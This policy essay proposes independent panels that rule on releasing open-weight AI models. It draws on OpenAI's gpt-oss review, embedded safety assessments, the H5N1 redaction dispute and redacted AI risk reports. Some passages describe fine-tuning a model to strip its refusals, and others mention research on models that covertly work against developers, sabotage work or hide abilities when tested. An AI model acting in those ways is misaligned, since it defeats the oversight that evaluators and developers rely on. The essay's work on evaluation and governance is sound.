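The researchers rewarded the model for complying with unsafe requests, which brought its refusal rate close to zero without much loss of general ability. They also trained versions to be as capable as possible in biology, using web browsing and specialist data, and in cybersecurity, using puzzles from hacking competitions. They assumed an attacker with technical skill, good infrastructure and a computing budget of at least $1 million, but who could not have built a model like gpt-oss from scratch.

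Under OpenAI's safety policy, the Preparedness Framework, a model reaches the "High" danger level in biology if it gives novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats. Overall, the retrained gpt-oss scored below o3, a closed model that OpenAI had already judged below High. It did slightly better than existing open-weight models on some biology tests.

SecureBio ran its own tests on a maliciously fine-tuned version of gpt-oss, which did three to five points better on average than DeepSeek R1-0528, the strongest open-weight model then available for comparison. Two more open models, Qwen 3 Thinking and Kimi K2, came out after SecureBio had finished. According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), the company's own follow-up tests found them competitive with the fine-tuned gpt-oss. OpenAI's conclusion that the release added little marginal risk therefore depended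 partly on comparisons that SecureBio had not made.

### What the reviewers received

METR later published an account of the review. OpenAI initially sent the reviewers:

- an early draft of its paper, with preliminary results from the malicious fine-tuning of o4-mini, one of its closed models;
- a detailed description of the data and tasks it used for the fine-tuning;
- transcripts of tests on o4-mini after the fine-tuning.

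The reviewers could then question the paper's authors for an hour. OpenAI heard the reviewers' advice before running the experiments on gpt-oss, so the advice could still change them. But METR was commenting on a method and had to trust OpenAI to apply it properly to the model people would download.

OpenAI accepted only recommendations that were relevant to catastrophic risk, proposed additional tests or better ways to bring out dangerous capabilities, and were feasible within 14 business days using data it could obtain. An earlier version of its guidelines had also covered ways to make the model safer. METR did not assess whether releasing the weights was a good idea. OpenAI also did not ask METR to consider attackers with more resources than the imaginary attacker, or a biology start-up that might heavily retrain the model and publish the new version for others to use.

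The 14-day limit would be the most damaging of these restrictions for a release panel, because a reviewer who thought an essential experiment would take two months could not recommend it under OpenAI's rules.

OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) explains why the company asked for a review of its methods instead of independent experiments. Malicious fine-tuning on this scale takes infrastructure and expertise that few organisations outside the major AI companies have, so OpenAI thought outsiders would be more useful checking its work than repeating it. This reasonably explains why OpenAI did the training itself. But outsiders can still take their own measurements without a large computing cluster, because they can test a model that OpenAI has already fine-tuned, as SecureBio did.

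### How OpenAI responded

METR made 17 recommendations and marked six as urgent. METR reports that OpenAI counted nine of the 17 as adopted, but the figures in METR's table add up to eight. The difference may be due to one urgent item that METR classed as only partly addressed.

OpenAI's model card lists 22 recommendations from all the reviewers. The company acted on 11 of them, including 9 of the 12 that reviewers had marked urgent. These totals don't quite match METR's. If METR made 17 of the recommendations, six of them urgent, the other reviewers would have made only five recommendations but six urgent ones, which is impossible. OpenAI may have merged similar suggestions from different reviewers. A panel could avoid small discrepancies like this by numbering its recommendations and agreeing with the developer on one public list of what happened to each.

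Several of METR's recommendations concerned ProtocolQA, a test of whether a model can find mistakes in laboratory procedures. o3 had already beaten experts' scores on three other biology tests, so METR thought the ProtocolQA result might determine whether a model counted as High. OpenAI switched to a corrected version of the test, because an earlier version had overestimated performance, and reran it on all the models. OpenAI also added training data on finding such mistakes, which made its worst-case estimate more credible.

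OpenAI published its reasons for rejecting three urgent recommendations. One was to drop ProtocolQA from the danger thresholds because it covered real laboratory problems imperfectly. OpenAI replied that dropping it would leave a major gap. Publishing these reasons was close to "comply or explain", though only on questions of method.

METR had less success when it asked for clear criteria for the High level. OpenAI had published experts' scores on individual tests, but not which of these a model would have to exceed. It told METR that it decided through "a holistic process" that also considered threats and safeguards. METR raised the issue again after OpenAI published its paper, and OpenAI answered that it had "internal pre-registered thresholds" for biology and chemistry, meaning thresholds recorded in advance. It did not share the thresholds, the reasons for them or how it had registered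 them. Outsiders could judge the quality of OpenAI's tests, but not how close gpt-oss had come to reaching the High level.

METR's nondisclosure agreement required OpenAI to approve its account. METR reports that it removed one passage at OpenAI's request, but that the approval process did not change its conclusions. The passage referred to differences between the published paper and an earlier draft, and OpenAI considers pre-release drafts confidential. METR had used these differences to discuss OpenAI's response to its recommendation on thresholds, the only urgent recommendation that METR considered not fully addressed.

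OpenAI's contracts with other assessors contain similar terms. According to excerpts that OpenAI published in November 2025, assessors need written approval before they publish, and their own work and the contract's terms count as confidential. OpenAI says it checks publications for confidentiality and accuracy. It offers to pay all its assessors, whatever they find, and some decline the money. METR was still under a nondisclosure agreement when it tested GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026 (METR, 2026). For that test, it could query the final version of the model directly and read its raw reasoning, but OpenAI's communications and legal staff still had to approve the report.

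### The promise of employee-like access

In September 2026 Anthropic pledged to let independent evaluators work inside the company with the same access as employees. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised to match that pledge. He said evaluators would have "employee-like access" to internal systems, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026).

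Apollo Research, which studies whether AI models secretly pursue their own goals, supported this kind of access in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026). It argued that testing only the finished model misses dangers that arise while a company uses the model internally, as well as weaknesses in the company's own controls. A model may also behave differently when it recognises a test. The company's controls matter less to a release panel, since they don't apply to downloaded weights, but a model that hid its abilities during tests could still mislead the panel.

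OpenAI published its priorities for outside assessors on 22 September. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that these priorities included checking the company's safety cases, which are structured arguments that it is managing a risk adequately. The safety cases would cover the release of models as well as their training and internal use. Developers would have time to fix problems before assessors made them public, and could request redactions.

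OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* followed on 16 November and named METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire as the assessors. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* quotes OpenAI as saying the assessors would receive "some of the same internal resources our researchers use", including source code, training data and monitoring systems. The first assessments concern models during training and internal use, so none covers a decision to publish weights.

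Two of the four assessors described their own terms, Apollo Research in *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) and Transluce in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*. The blogger thezvi quoted OpenAI's plans for all four at length in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, and UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety* gave more detail on Apollo's access.

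| Assessor | Task | Access | Main limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Find out whether models could covertly work against their developers, and whether OpenAI would notice | Relevant code, datasets, training records and intermediate versions of models; six people for four months | OpenAI selects the employees they may talk to, and can withhold information for security or intellectual property reasons |
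| METR | Look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run (training by reward) | Versions of the model from that run, with its training, test and monitoring records | Covers one run, which is narrower than METR had proposed |
| Transluce | Judge OpenAI's own tests for deception and similar behaviour | A handful of models, selected tests, many transcripts and safety documents; six weeks | OpenAI approves the staff and any further access |
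| Goodfire | Monitor and debug training by studying the inside of models | "Deep access" to models and systems | The main audience is OpenAI's own researchers |

Transluce writes that its access is "not comparable" to an employee's. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four assessors seemed to be allowed to talk to OpenAI employees and that none could read Slack, the company's internal messaging system. She thought interviews mattered because employees can tell outside researchers what they are missing. thezvi welcomed the programme and its choice of assessors, but pointed out that none of them would check whether OpenAI follows its safety commitments.

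OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for embedded assessments and that it expects to deepen these relationships over time. It also said that assessors can ask to speak to employees not on the approved list. Tomek Korbak, one of three safety employees OpenAI had recently fired, called Altman's promise "an awkward overpromise" that the company wanted to abandon. He may have a grievance, but he also had direct experience of such work as OpenAI's technical contact for outside investigators of the Hugging Face attack.

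Mother Jones, whose parent company is suing OpenAI over copyright, was more critical, objecting that OpenAI had the final say on much of what the assessors would investigate and gave each of them different terms. It also quoted an October proposal in which METR asked for access to code and infrastructure "comparable to what an employee studying similar questions would typically have". OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that it had agreed to something "less expansive" than METR proposed.

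The new publication terms are still better than those METR had in 2025. OpenAI agreed not to withhold information from Apollo, or ask Apollo to redact findings, merely because the material is unfavourable. Apollo can also explain publicly how any redactions affect its conclusions. Transluce takes no payment and will report which access requests OpenAI refused. It will also give its complete findings to OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee, which can halt a release.

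But Transluce cannot publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. Like the terms Axon's board members signed, this rule would prevent a release panel from speaking publicly about its findings until the weights were released. Transluce and OpenAI plan a longer assessment in early 2027, after the pilot. It would be closer to a release panel's work because it would include information on how test results affect release decisions.

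### The access a panel on open weights needs

A release panel has a narrower question to answer than an embedded assessor, so it doesn't need to see everything an employee can. The gpt-oss review suggests what the panel would need.

| What the panel needs | Why | What happened with gpt-oss |
|---|---|---|
| The final weights | Earlier versions may behave differently | METR initially saw results from another model |
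| The right to fine-tune | Attackers will do it | OpenAI did the fine-tuning, and SecureBio tested the result |
| Computing power | A weak attack would underestimate the danger | OpenAI used its own |
| Summaries of the training data | To tell real ability from memorised answers, and to see what attackers might add | Reviewers got a description of the fine-tuning data |
| Thresholds fixed in advance | The developer could otherwise move the pass mark after seeing the scores | OpenAI did not disclose them |
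| Staff interviews | Employees know which tests went badly or never took place | Reviewers had one hour with the paper's authors |
| Time | Some experiments cannot be rushed | Recommendations had to be feasible in 14 business days |

The panel has to make sure that the weights it tests are the ones the developer publishes. The tests in OpenAI's paper used a nearly finished version of gpt-oss, which the researchers said had similar capabilities to the release version used for the model card. A cryptographic hash is a short code computed from a file, and it changes if anyone alters the file. A panel could publish the hash of the weights it tested, and anyone could then compare it with the hash of the published weights.

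Computing is probably the most expensive item. A panel with $100,000 could not reproduce an attack by someone with more than $1 million to spend. Instead, the developer could do the training to the panel's instructions, while the panel chooses some of the data and keeps its test questions secret. METR's November terms are a partial precedent because they let METR set its own priorities and repeat its experiments within the agreed training run. The panel would still need to train its own version occasionally, because otherwise nobody would know if a reassuring result came from the developer putting little effort into the attack.

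Reviewers also need information about training data. OpenAI filtered hazardous biological material out of gpt-oss's training data and roughly halved several biology datasets, yet gpt-oss did about as well on biology tests as o4-mini, which had not had the same reduction. A panel that knew only about the filtering might have overestimated the protection. Training data can also make test scores misleading. OpenAI trained the cybersecurity version of gpt-oss on college-level hacking puzzles, so it left that version's scores on those puzzles out of the model card.

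METR suggested that developers could update their thresholds regularly, as long as they showed each update to the public or to outside reviewers before running any test that used it. A release panel could hold a dated copy of the thresholds, and the developer would have to explain any later change. This would allow new tests without letting the developer choose a threshold to suit a particular model.

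Interviews are useful only if employees feel free to talk. thezvi notes that OpenAI fired three safety employees, ostensibly for sharing information inappropriately during an outside collaboration. Whether or not the firings were justified, they could discourage others from speaking to assessors. Apollo also can't publish what it learns from employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. A panel could accept a similar rule if it could demand relevant documents based on what employees said. It should be able to contact anyone who worked on the model without asking managers first.

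Too little time can make a review worse, as the Hugging Face investigation shows. Mother Jones reports that three outside researchers had six days on site in total. They had so much material that they gave much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgement they considered significantly worse than a human researcher's. To finish within a 30-day limit, a panel could run most tests on an earlier version of the model and repeat the most important ones on the final weights.

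### Security and trade secrets

Developers have good reasons to limit access. Each additional person with a copy of the weights could leak or lose them, and a leak would have the same effect as releasing a model the panel might reject. The maliciously fine-tuned version is even more dangerous, and OpenAI never published the one it made. Developers also want to protect their training methods from competitors, some of which may later employ the panel's members.

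The trade-secret argument for withholding weights from a panel is weaker for open-weight models than for closed ones, because the developer already plans to publish the weights. The developer can still make this argument for its training code, its data and any unreleased closed models it used for comparison. The panel usually needs only summaries of these, or a chance to inspect the originals without taking copies.

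Several of OpenAI's existing arrangements would help with security. Transluce's staff will work at OpenAI's offices on OpenAI's devices, so sensitive files don't have to leave the building. OpenAI screens them for security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest. For earlier assessments, OpenAI gave some testers models without the usual safeguards, but with additional security controls, and agreed not to retain their data where necessary. Not retaining data protects the testers, because a developer that kept their questions could train its next model on them.

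If the panel works on the developer's machines, the developer could watch which dangers it is investigating. A secure laboratory run by someone else would avoid this, but the developer would have to send the weights there. For most models, a locked-down system at the developer's offices seems good enough, provided that the developer has agreed not to read the panel's work and an outside security firm checks that it doesn't.

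The developer should also not have the final decision on who does the testing. Screening for criminal records or ties to competitors is sensible, but an unrestricted right to approve staff lets a developer exclude the most demanding testers. Instead, the developer could object to a named person and give its reasons, and someone outside the company would decide.

Developers also need to face a consequence for refusing access. If OpenAI denies it access, Transluce can appeal to the company's executives and then to the Safety and Security Committee, and it can tell the public what it was refused. That may embarrass OpenAI, but it would not delay a release. Unless a law compels the developer to hand over the evidence, the panel needs a contract that bars the developer from releasing the weights until the panel has received that evidence.

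## Publishing reasons without publishing the hazard

A panel has to decide how much of the evidence it has seen to publish. If it publishes only a verdict, outsiders can't check its reasoning, and the next developer can't tell what would pass. But a full account of why a model is dangerous could help someone misuse it, or misuse a similar model that is already public. For example, if the panel explained which extra training had made a model useful to attackers, attackers could try the same training on any open model of similar ability.

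Attackers would learn even from a bare refusal that models of this kind can do something dangerous and that the developer is holding weights worth stealing. If the panel usually reported on biology and cybersecurity but left biology out of one ruling, readers would guess that the hazard was biological. Using the same headings in every ruling would prevent this, but no format can hide the refusal itself.

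### The advice to withhold two bird flu papers

The US National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB) faced this problem in 2011. It advises the government on biological research that someone could misuse. That October the government asked it to review two unpublished papers on whether the H5N1 bird flu virus could become transmissible between mammals. H5N1 rarely infected people, but about 60 percent of those known to have caught it had died. Ron Fouchier's team in the Netherlands had sent one paper to *Science*, and Yoshihiro Kawaoka's team in the United States and Japan had sent the other to *Nature*.

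The first board members to read the papers received them by courier, with orders to destroy them afterwards. The board deliberated for five and a half weeks, in hundreds of emails and more than 24 hours of conference calls, according to Scientific American's *Biosecurity Panel Flailed in Oversight of Mutant Bird Flu*. On 21 November it recommended that the journals publish the conclusions but leave out the details needed to repeat the experiments, which only approved scientists and health officials would get. The board had never recommended such a restriction before.

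The health department accepted the advice and announced it on 20 December. The advice was not binding, but the journals held the papers back. CIDRAP News' *US government urges journals to omit details of two H5N1 studies* reported that Fouchier's team "grudgingly agreed" to revise its paper while still disagreeing with the board.

On 31 January 2012 the board's members explained their ruling in *Science*, in an article reprinted in the National Academies' *Perspectives on Research with H5N1 Avian Influenza* (2013). They set out the question the government had asked, wrote that the possible harm was "of unusually high magnitude" and exceeded the benefits of full publication, and reported that they had been unanimous. They repeated none of the withheld details, which shows that it is possible to give intelligible reasons for a ruling about a dangerous finding without revealing them. But readers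 still couldn't check the most important judgement, how easily someone else could repeat the work. The explanation also came six weeks after the announcement, when the argument was well under way.

Some critics thought secrecy would slow the defence against a pandemic. Zimmer (2011) reported in *Should the new flu stay secret* that the virologist Vincent Racaniello wanted the research published so that others could build on it. Racaniello pointed out that unknown scientists often do the best experiments, and a list of approved readers would probably leave them out.

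The more damaging criticism was that nobody had worked out how to get the details to the people who needed them. The board's acting chair, Paul Keim, said this was "not our job", according to Scientific American's *Call to Censor Bird Flu Studies Draws Fire*. In February the World Health Organization (WHO) brought 22 people to Geneva to read the full and redacted papers under tight security. They concluded that redaction was "not viable" for these papers. There was no system for sharing the details confidentially across many countries, and some participants thought specialists could work out what was missing anyway. Most of the group were academic flu researchers, who had an interest in open publication, but the board's members later ran into the same practical obstacles.

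### The reversal of March 2012

The board met again on 29 and 30 March to consider revised versions of the papers. It voted unanimously for publishing Kawaoka's paper in full, and 12–6 for publishing the data, methods and conclusions of Fouchier's after some further scientific corrections.

NSABB's *Findings and Recommendations* (2012) gave both sides' reasons. The majority thought the revised papers would not enable anyone to do harm in the near term, that the results might help health officials monitor the virus, and that withholding them could damage international cooperation. The minority thought Fouchier's paper did enable near-term misuse and doubted that health officials could benefit from it soon. Readers could see from these reasons, but not from the 12–6 vote alone, that the two sides disagreed largely about the factual question of whether Fouchier's paper described a virus that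 was both highly dangerous and able to spread through the air.

The vote is still easy to misread because the members had to choose between full publication and none. Francis Collins, the director of NIH, had told the board that export controls and other countries' freedom-of-information laws made it impossible to set up selective access quickly. Keim and several colleagues said afterwards that they would have preferred controlled access. A release panel should list the options it had, because a vote to approve a model means less if the panel could not order a delay.

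Michael Osterholm, one of the six dissenters, complained in a leaked letter that the meeting's picture of risks and benefits was "one-sided" and that some of the technical experts had a stake in the result. He also called the classified security briefing one of the most incomplete and useless he had ever heard (CIDRAP News, *NSABB member says officials stacked deck for board's H5N1 decision*, 2012). Osterholm's own research centre publishes CIDRAP News. Amy Patterson of NIH replied that some of his claims rested on misunderstandings and that he had not commented on the draft agenda when he had the chance (CIDRAP News, *NIH rejects charge it slanted the H5N1 agenda for NSABB*, 2012).

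Outsiders couldn't settle this dispute because they had not heard the briefing. Secrecy can hide weak evidence as well as dangerous evidence, and only people who have seen the evidence can tell which it is. A panel's rules should therefore let dissenting members say publicly that they found the secret evidence weak, without describing it.

The board's independence was also in doubt. NIH had paid for the bird flu research, ran the board and funded some of its members' own work. One of them, Michael Imperiale, admitted to Scientific American that it had crossed his mind that he might be going against his own funder, but said he had followed his conscience. Anthony Fauci, who headed NIH's infectious disease institute, called the idea of retaliation against members "preposterous".

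A release panel would have one advantage over the NSABB, which was deciding what to remove from papers that scientists all over the world wanted to use. A panel can't remove the dangerous part of a set of weights, so it would redact only its own ruling, and few people need to read the full ruling. Sharing a confidential annex with ten named people is much easier than sharing flu data with health agencies in dozens of countries. The other weakness remains, since a specialist may be able to guess what the annex contains.

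### Open and closed judgments

Courts have had to give reasons based on secret evidence for much longer. In some British national security cases, the judge hears part of the evidence with one party and its lawyers excluded. A security-cleared lawyer called a special advocate represents that party's interests in the closed hearing, but generally can't talk to the party about the case after seeing the secret material. The judge then writes an open judgment for everyone and a closed one for those allowed to read it.

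The excluded party may also be entitled to a summary, known as a gist. In *Home Secretary v AF (No 3)* (2009), which concerned terrorism suspects under restrictions, the House of Lords held that a suspect must learn enough about the allegations to give the special advocate effective instructions. If the government would not reveal that much, it could not rely on the evidence.

A later case involved more secrecy than the decision needed. In *Bank Mellat v HM Treasury* (2013), an Iranian bank challenged British sanctions. The Treasury asked the Supreme Court to read a closed judgment from a lower court, and the judges reluctantly held a closed hearing to do so. They found nothing in the judgment that could have affected their reasoning. The court advised judges to say as much as they can openly about closed material and to identify every conclusion that depends on it.

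A release panel could adopt that last rule directly. It would mark each finding in the open ruling that rests on the annex, so that readers know which parts they are taking on trust. The gist would mostly be for outsiders, because the developer has usually supplied the evidence. But when the panel runs its own tests, it may want to hide the questions from the developer. The developer should then get a summary detailed enough for it to challenge the result, including, for example, the skills tested, the number of questions and the scores of the models used for comparison.

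The panel would also need a kind of special advocate, a security-cleared lawyer who could read the annex and argue for moving passages into the open ruling. The developer will argue for secrecy, and members may find it safer to agree. Without such a lawyer, nobody in the room would represent the researchers and rival companies who want to know the reasons.

### Risk reports that outsiders have read in full

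AI developers have started to publish redacted safety reports and let outside reviewers read the full text. These reports cover the risks of a company's models, not the decision to publish weights, but they show how redaction works in practice.

Anthropic (2025) released a pilot report on the risk that its Claude Opus 4 model might sabotage people's work in ways that led to a catastrophe. It removed text on two grounds: that the text would make misuse easier, or that it would reveal commercially sensitive information without enough benefit to the public. METR, the evaluation nonprofit that had advised on gpt-oss, read both versions. Anthropic asked it to comment publicly on four things, which METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) lists:

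- how much Anthropic had removed, and what kind of information it was;
- whether METR agreed with the stated reasons;
- whether the redactions struck a fair balance between the company's interests and the public's;
- whether any of the missing text mattered to METR's disagreements with the report.

METR found the redactions small and reasonable on balance. Anthropic had marked each one in the text, which helped readers trust that the rest was complete. But METR asked for a summary of some missing evidence on how Opus 4 differed from other Claude models. Anthropic then added to the public report that it had given METR an estimate of the increase in computing, but it did not publish the estimate. Readers learned less than they would have from a court's gist, but they knew that the evidence existed and who had seen it.

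The practice continued in 2026. In March, METR (2026) published two reviews of Anthropic's sabotage report on Claude Opus 4.6, with an appendix explaining how the second differed from the first. For these reviews, METR read a version of the report containing five passages that the public version lacked, according to its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*. In May, METR (2026) reviewed the section of another Anthropic report on AI that automates research, and tried to indicate where its conclusions relied on nonpublic evidence, much as the Supreme Court had advised judges to do.

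METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), a study of Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, says in one sentence at the top that the companies' redacted information was not important to its conclusions, except where the text notes otherwise. A release panel could put a similar sentence in every ruling. It would take up almost no space, and a member who signed it falsely would be taking a personal risk.

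This kind of assurance depends on an outsider reading the text. Anthropic's next risk report came out on 14 August 2026, and The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* described an incident that the company had redacted in full. Anthropic had used its own Mythos 5 model to review the draft report. The review ranked the incident among the most informative about how Anthropic's models behave and stated that the company could have published a more general account. Anthropic deserves credit for publishing this criticism, but a company's own model is not an independent reviewer.

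Anthropic says its Long-Term Benefit Trust has been able since April to request an outside review of these reports and approve the reviewers. The Trust had not requested one in August. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (Zvi, 2026) recommended that it do so next time. Without such a review, the public cannot tell whether the missing incident was hazardous, commercially sensitive or just embarrassing.

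### Hazardous data held by a third party

In 2012 both sides of the NSABB wanted a secure way to share sensitive results with people who had a legitimate need for them. A *Science* paper was published with such a system in October 2025. Researchers led by Microsoft had found that AI tools could redesign dangerous proteins so that DNA suppliers' order-screening software sometimes missed them. They told the software's makers confidentially and helped them improve it before publishing anything.

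The published paper leaves out the most sensitive data and code. The International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science (IBBIS), a nonprofit based in Geneva, holds them. IBBIS checks who each applicant is and what the data are for, and successful applicants sign an agreement on how they will use the material. The researchers sorted the data into tiers by hazard, so someone who needs only the less dangerous part doesn't get the rest. The arrangement also provides for relaxing the restrictions later, and for a successor if IBBIS closes. Microsoft gave IBBIS an endowment to pay for this.

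This answers the practical objection that defeated redaction in 2012, at least for one paper. It worked partly because the researchers, the journal and the nonprofit agreed on the terms before publication, whereas the NSABB recommended redactions first and left others to work out how to share the details. Racaniello's objection still applies, because a well-known laboratory can show a legitimate need more easily than an unknown researcher can. The holder could publish how many requests it refuses and let applicants appeal.

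A release panel could deposit its annexes with a similar body. A panel in another country could then learn how a model had failed without asking the developer, and a software company could find out about a flaw in its product. The records would also survive if the developer closed the panel. The panel could publish a cryptographic hash of the annex with each ruling. If the annex later became public, anyone could confirm that nobody had rewritten it.

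### Who holds the redaction pen

A developer might want to keep three kinds of information out of a ruling: dangerous details, trade secrets, and evidence that it did something badly. Only the first two justify secrecy, but a developer can make the third look like either. For example, it might claim that describing a botched test would help attackers, when the description would mainly show that the developer had skipped half the work.

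The accepted grounds for redaction also tend to extend beyond hazard. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) gives training methods and the organisations the company works with as examples of what redactions protect. The passage METR removed from its gpt-oss review at OpenAI's request concerned an unpublished draft rather than a hazard. Anthropic's February 2026 risk report omits even the title of one appendix, which the table of contents lists as "[Appendix redacted]". There may be good reasons for each of these, but readers can't assess reasons they don't know. Schuett and colleagues expect that most AI companies have internal policies on hazardous information and keep them private, which makes it hard to hold a company to its own standard.

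Giving the panel sole control would not fully solve the problem. Members could hide their own weak reasoning in the annex, and a cautious panel might withhold far too much, since people would blame it for a leak but rarely for an unhelpful ruling. It seems better to split the decision:

1. The developer has five working days to propose redactions to the draft ruling. For each one it must choose a ground from a short published list, and embarrassment is not on the list.
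2. The panel accepts or rejects each proposal and adds any redactions of its own.
3. The developer, a dissenting member or the cleared lawyer who argues for openness can appeal to a referee, such as a retired judge with a technical adviser, who must decide within ten days.
4. Meanwhile the panel publishes the rest of the ruling on time, and marks the place, length and ground of every gap.

The panel withholds disputed passages until the referee decides, because it can't take them back once they are public. This favours the developer for ten days, but the developer can't use the dispute to delay the verdict. No one should be able to redact the verdict, the votes, any refusal by the developer to provide evidence, or the existence of a dissent.

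The referee could test a developer's claim that a passage is hazardous by asking a specialist to read it with the developer's name removed. If the passage would be harmless in a ruling about another company, the developer is probably protecting its reputation. The referee could also publish each year how many redactions each developer had requested and how many were upheld. This would make it harder for a developer whose claims usually failed to make new ones.

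If a government runs the panel, freedom-of-information laws could force the panel to release an annex, or let officials withhold an entire ruling under a broad exemption. The law that creates the panel should exempt only the annex, and only for as long as the referee agrees.

### A model ruling

The table drafts a ruling on an invented model. A panel of nine has voted to delay the weights for 90 days.

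| Part | What the public reads | What goes in the annex |
|---|---|---|
| Question | May the developer publish the weights on 1 March, assuming that users will remove the safeguards? The panel could approve, set conditions, delay or refuse. | Nothing |
| Evidence seen | The final weights and their hash, the panel's own fine-tuned version, test results, a summary of the training data and nine staff interviews | Test questions, transcripts and fine-tuning methods |
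| Evidence refused | The developer did not provide records of an earlier failed test. It cited a contract with a supplier. | The supplier's name |
| Threshold | The model must not make a serious attack substantially easier than the best open model available on 10 January. The panel fixed the pass marks that day, before testing. | The exact pass marks, if they would reveal the test |
| Finding on biology | Below the threshold, with high confidence. This finding relies on the annex. | Scores on individual tasks |
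| Finding on cybersecurity | Above the threshold, with moderate confidence. This finding relies on the annex. | The tasks the model completed and the software affected |
| Vote and dissent | 6–3 for delay. The minority thinks defenders would gain more than attackers from immediate release. | Any part of the dissent that discusses particular tasks |
| Conditions | The developer may offer hosted access now. It may publish the weights after 90 days, unless new tests show a greater danger. | Instructions to the makers of the affected software |
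| Annex | 31 pages. The readers are the panel, two named people at the developer, the regulator, the referee and the security teams of the affected software makers, who get only the pages about their products. | The log of who has opened it |
| Review of redactions | Cybersecurity in six months, biology in two years, trade secrets in one year | Nothing |

The panel's published findings give a level of danger and a level of confidence instead of a score. This makes it harder for outsiders to check how close the model came to the threshold, but a precise score on a known test could help an attacker choose between models. If a test is already public and its subject is harmless, the panel should publish the score.

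An approval may need a more careful annex than a refusal, because readers can download an approved model and try anything the ruling describes. After a refusal, they can only try it on other models, which may be less capable. Approvals are also easier to check, since researchers can run their own tests on the published weights and compare the results with the panel's.

The review dates differ because the hazards fade at different speeds. Once software makers have fixed a flaw and most users have installed the fix, describing the flaw does little harm. Biological details may stay dangerous for decades. A trade-secret redaction should lapse if nobody has reviewed it by its date, but a hazard redaction should stay until the referee has reviewed it. A missed deadline would then never expose dangerous details, and a developer that still wanted to protect its methods would have to ask again before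 the date and give its reasons.
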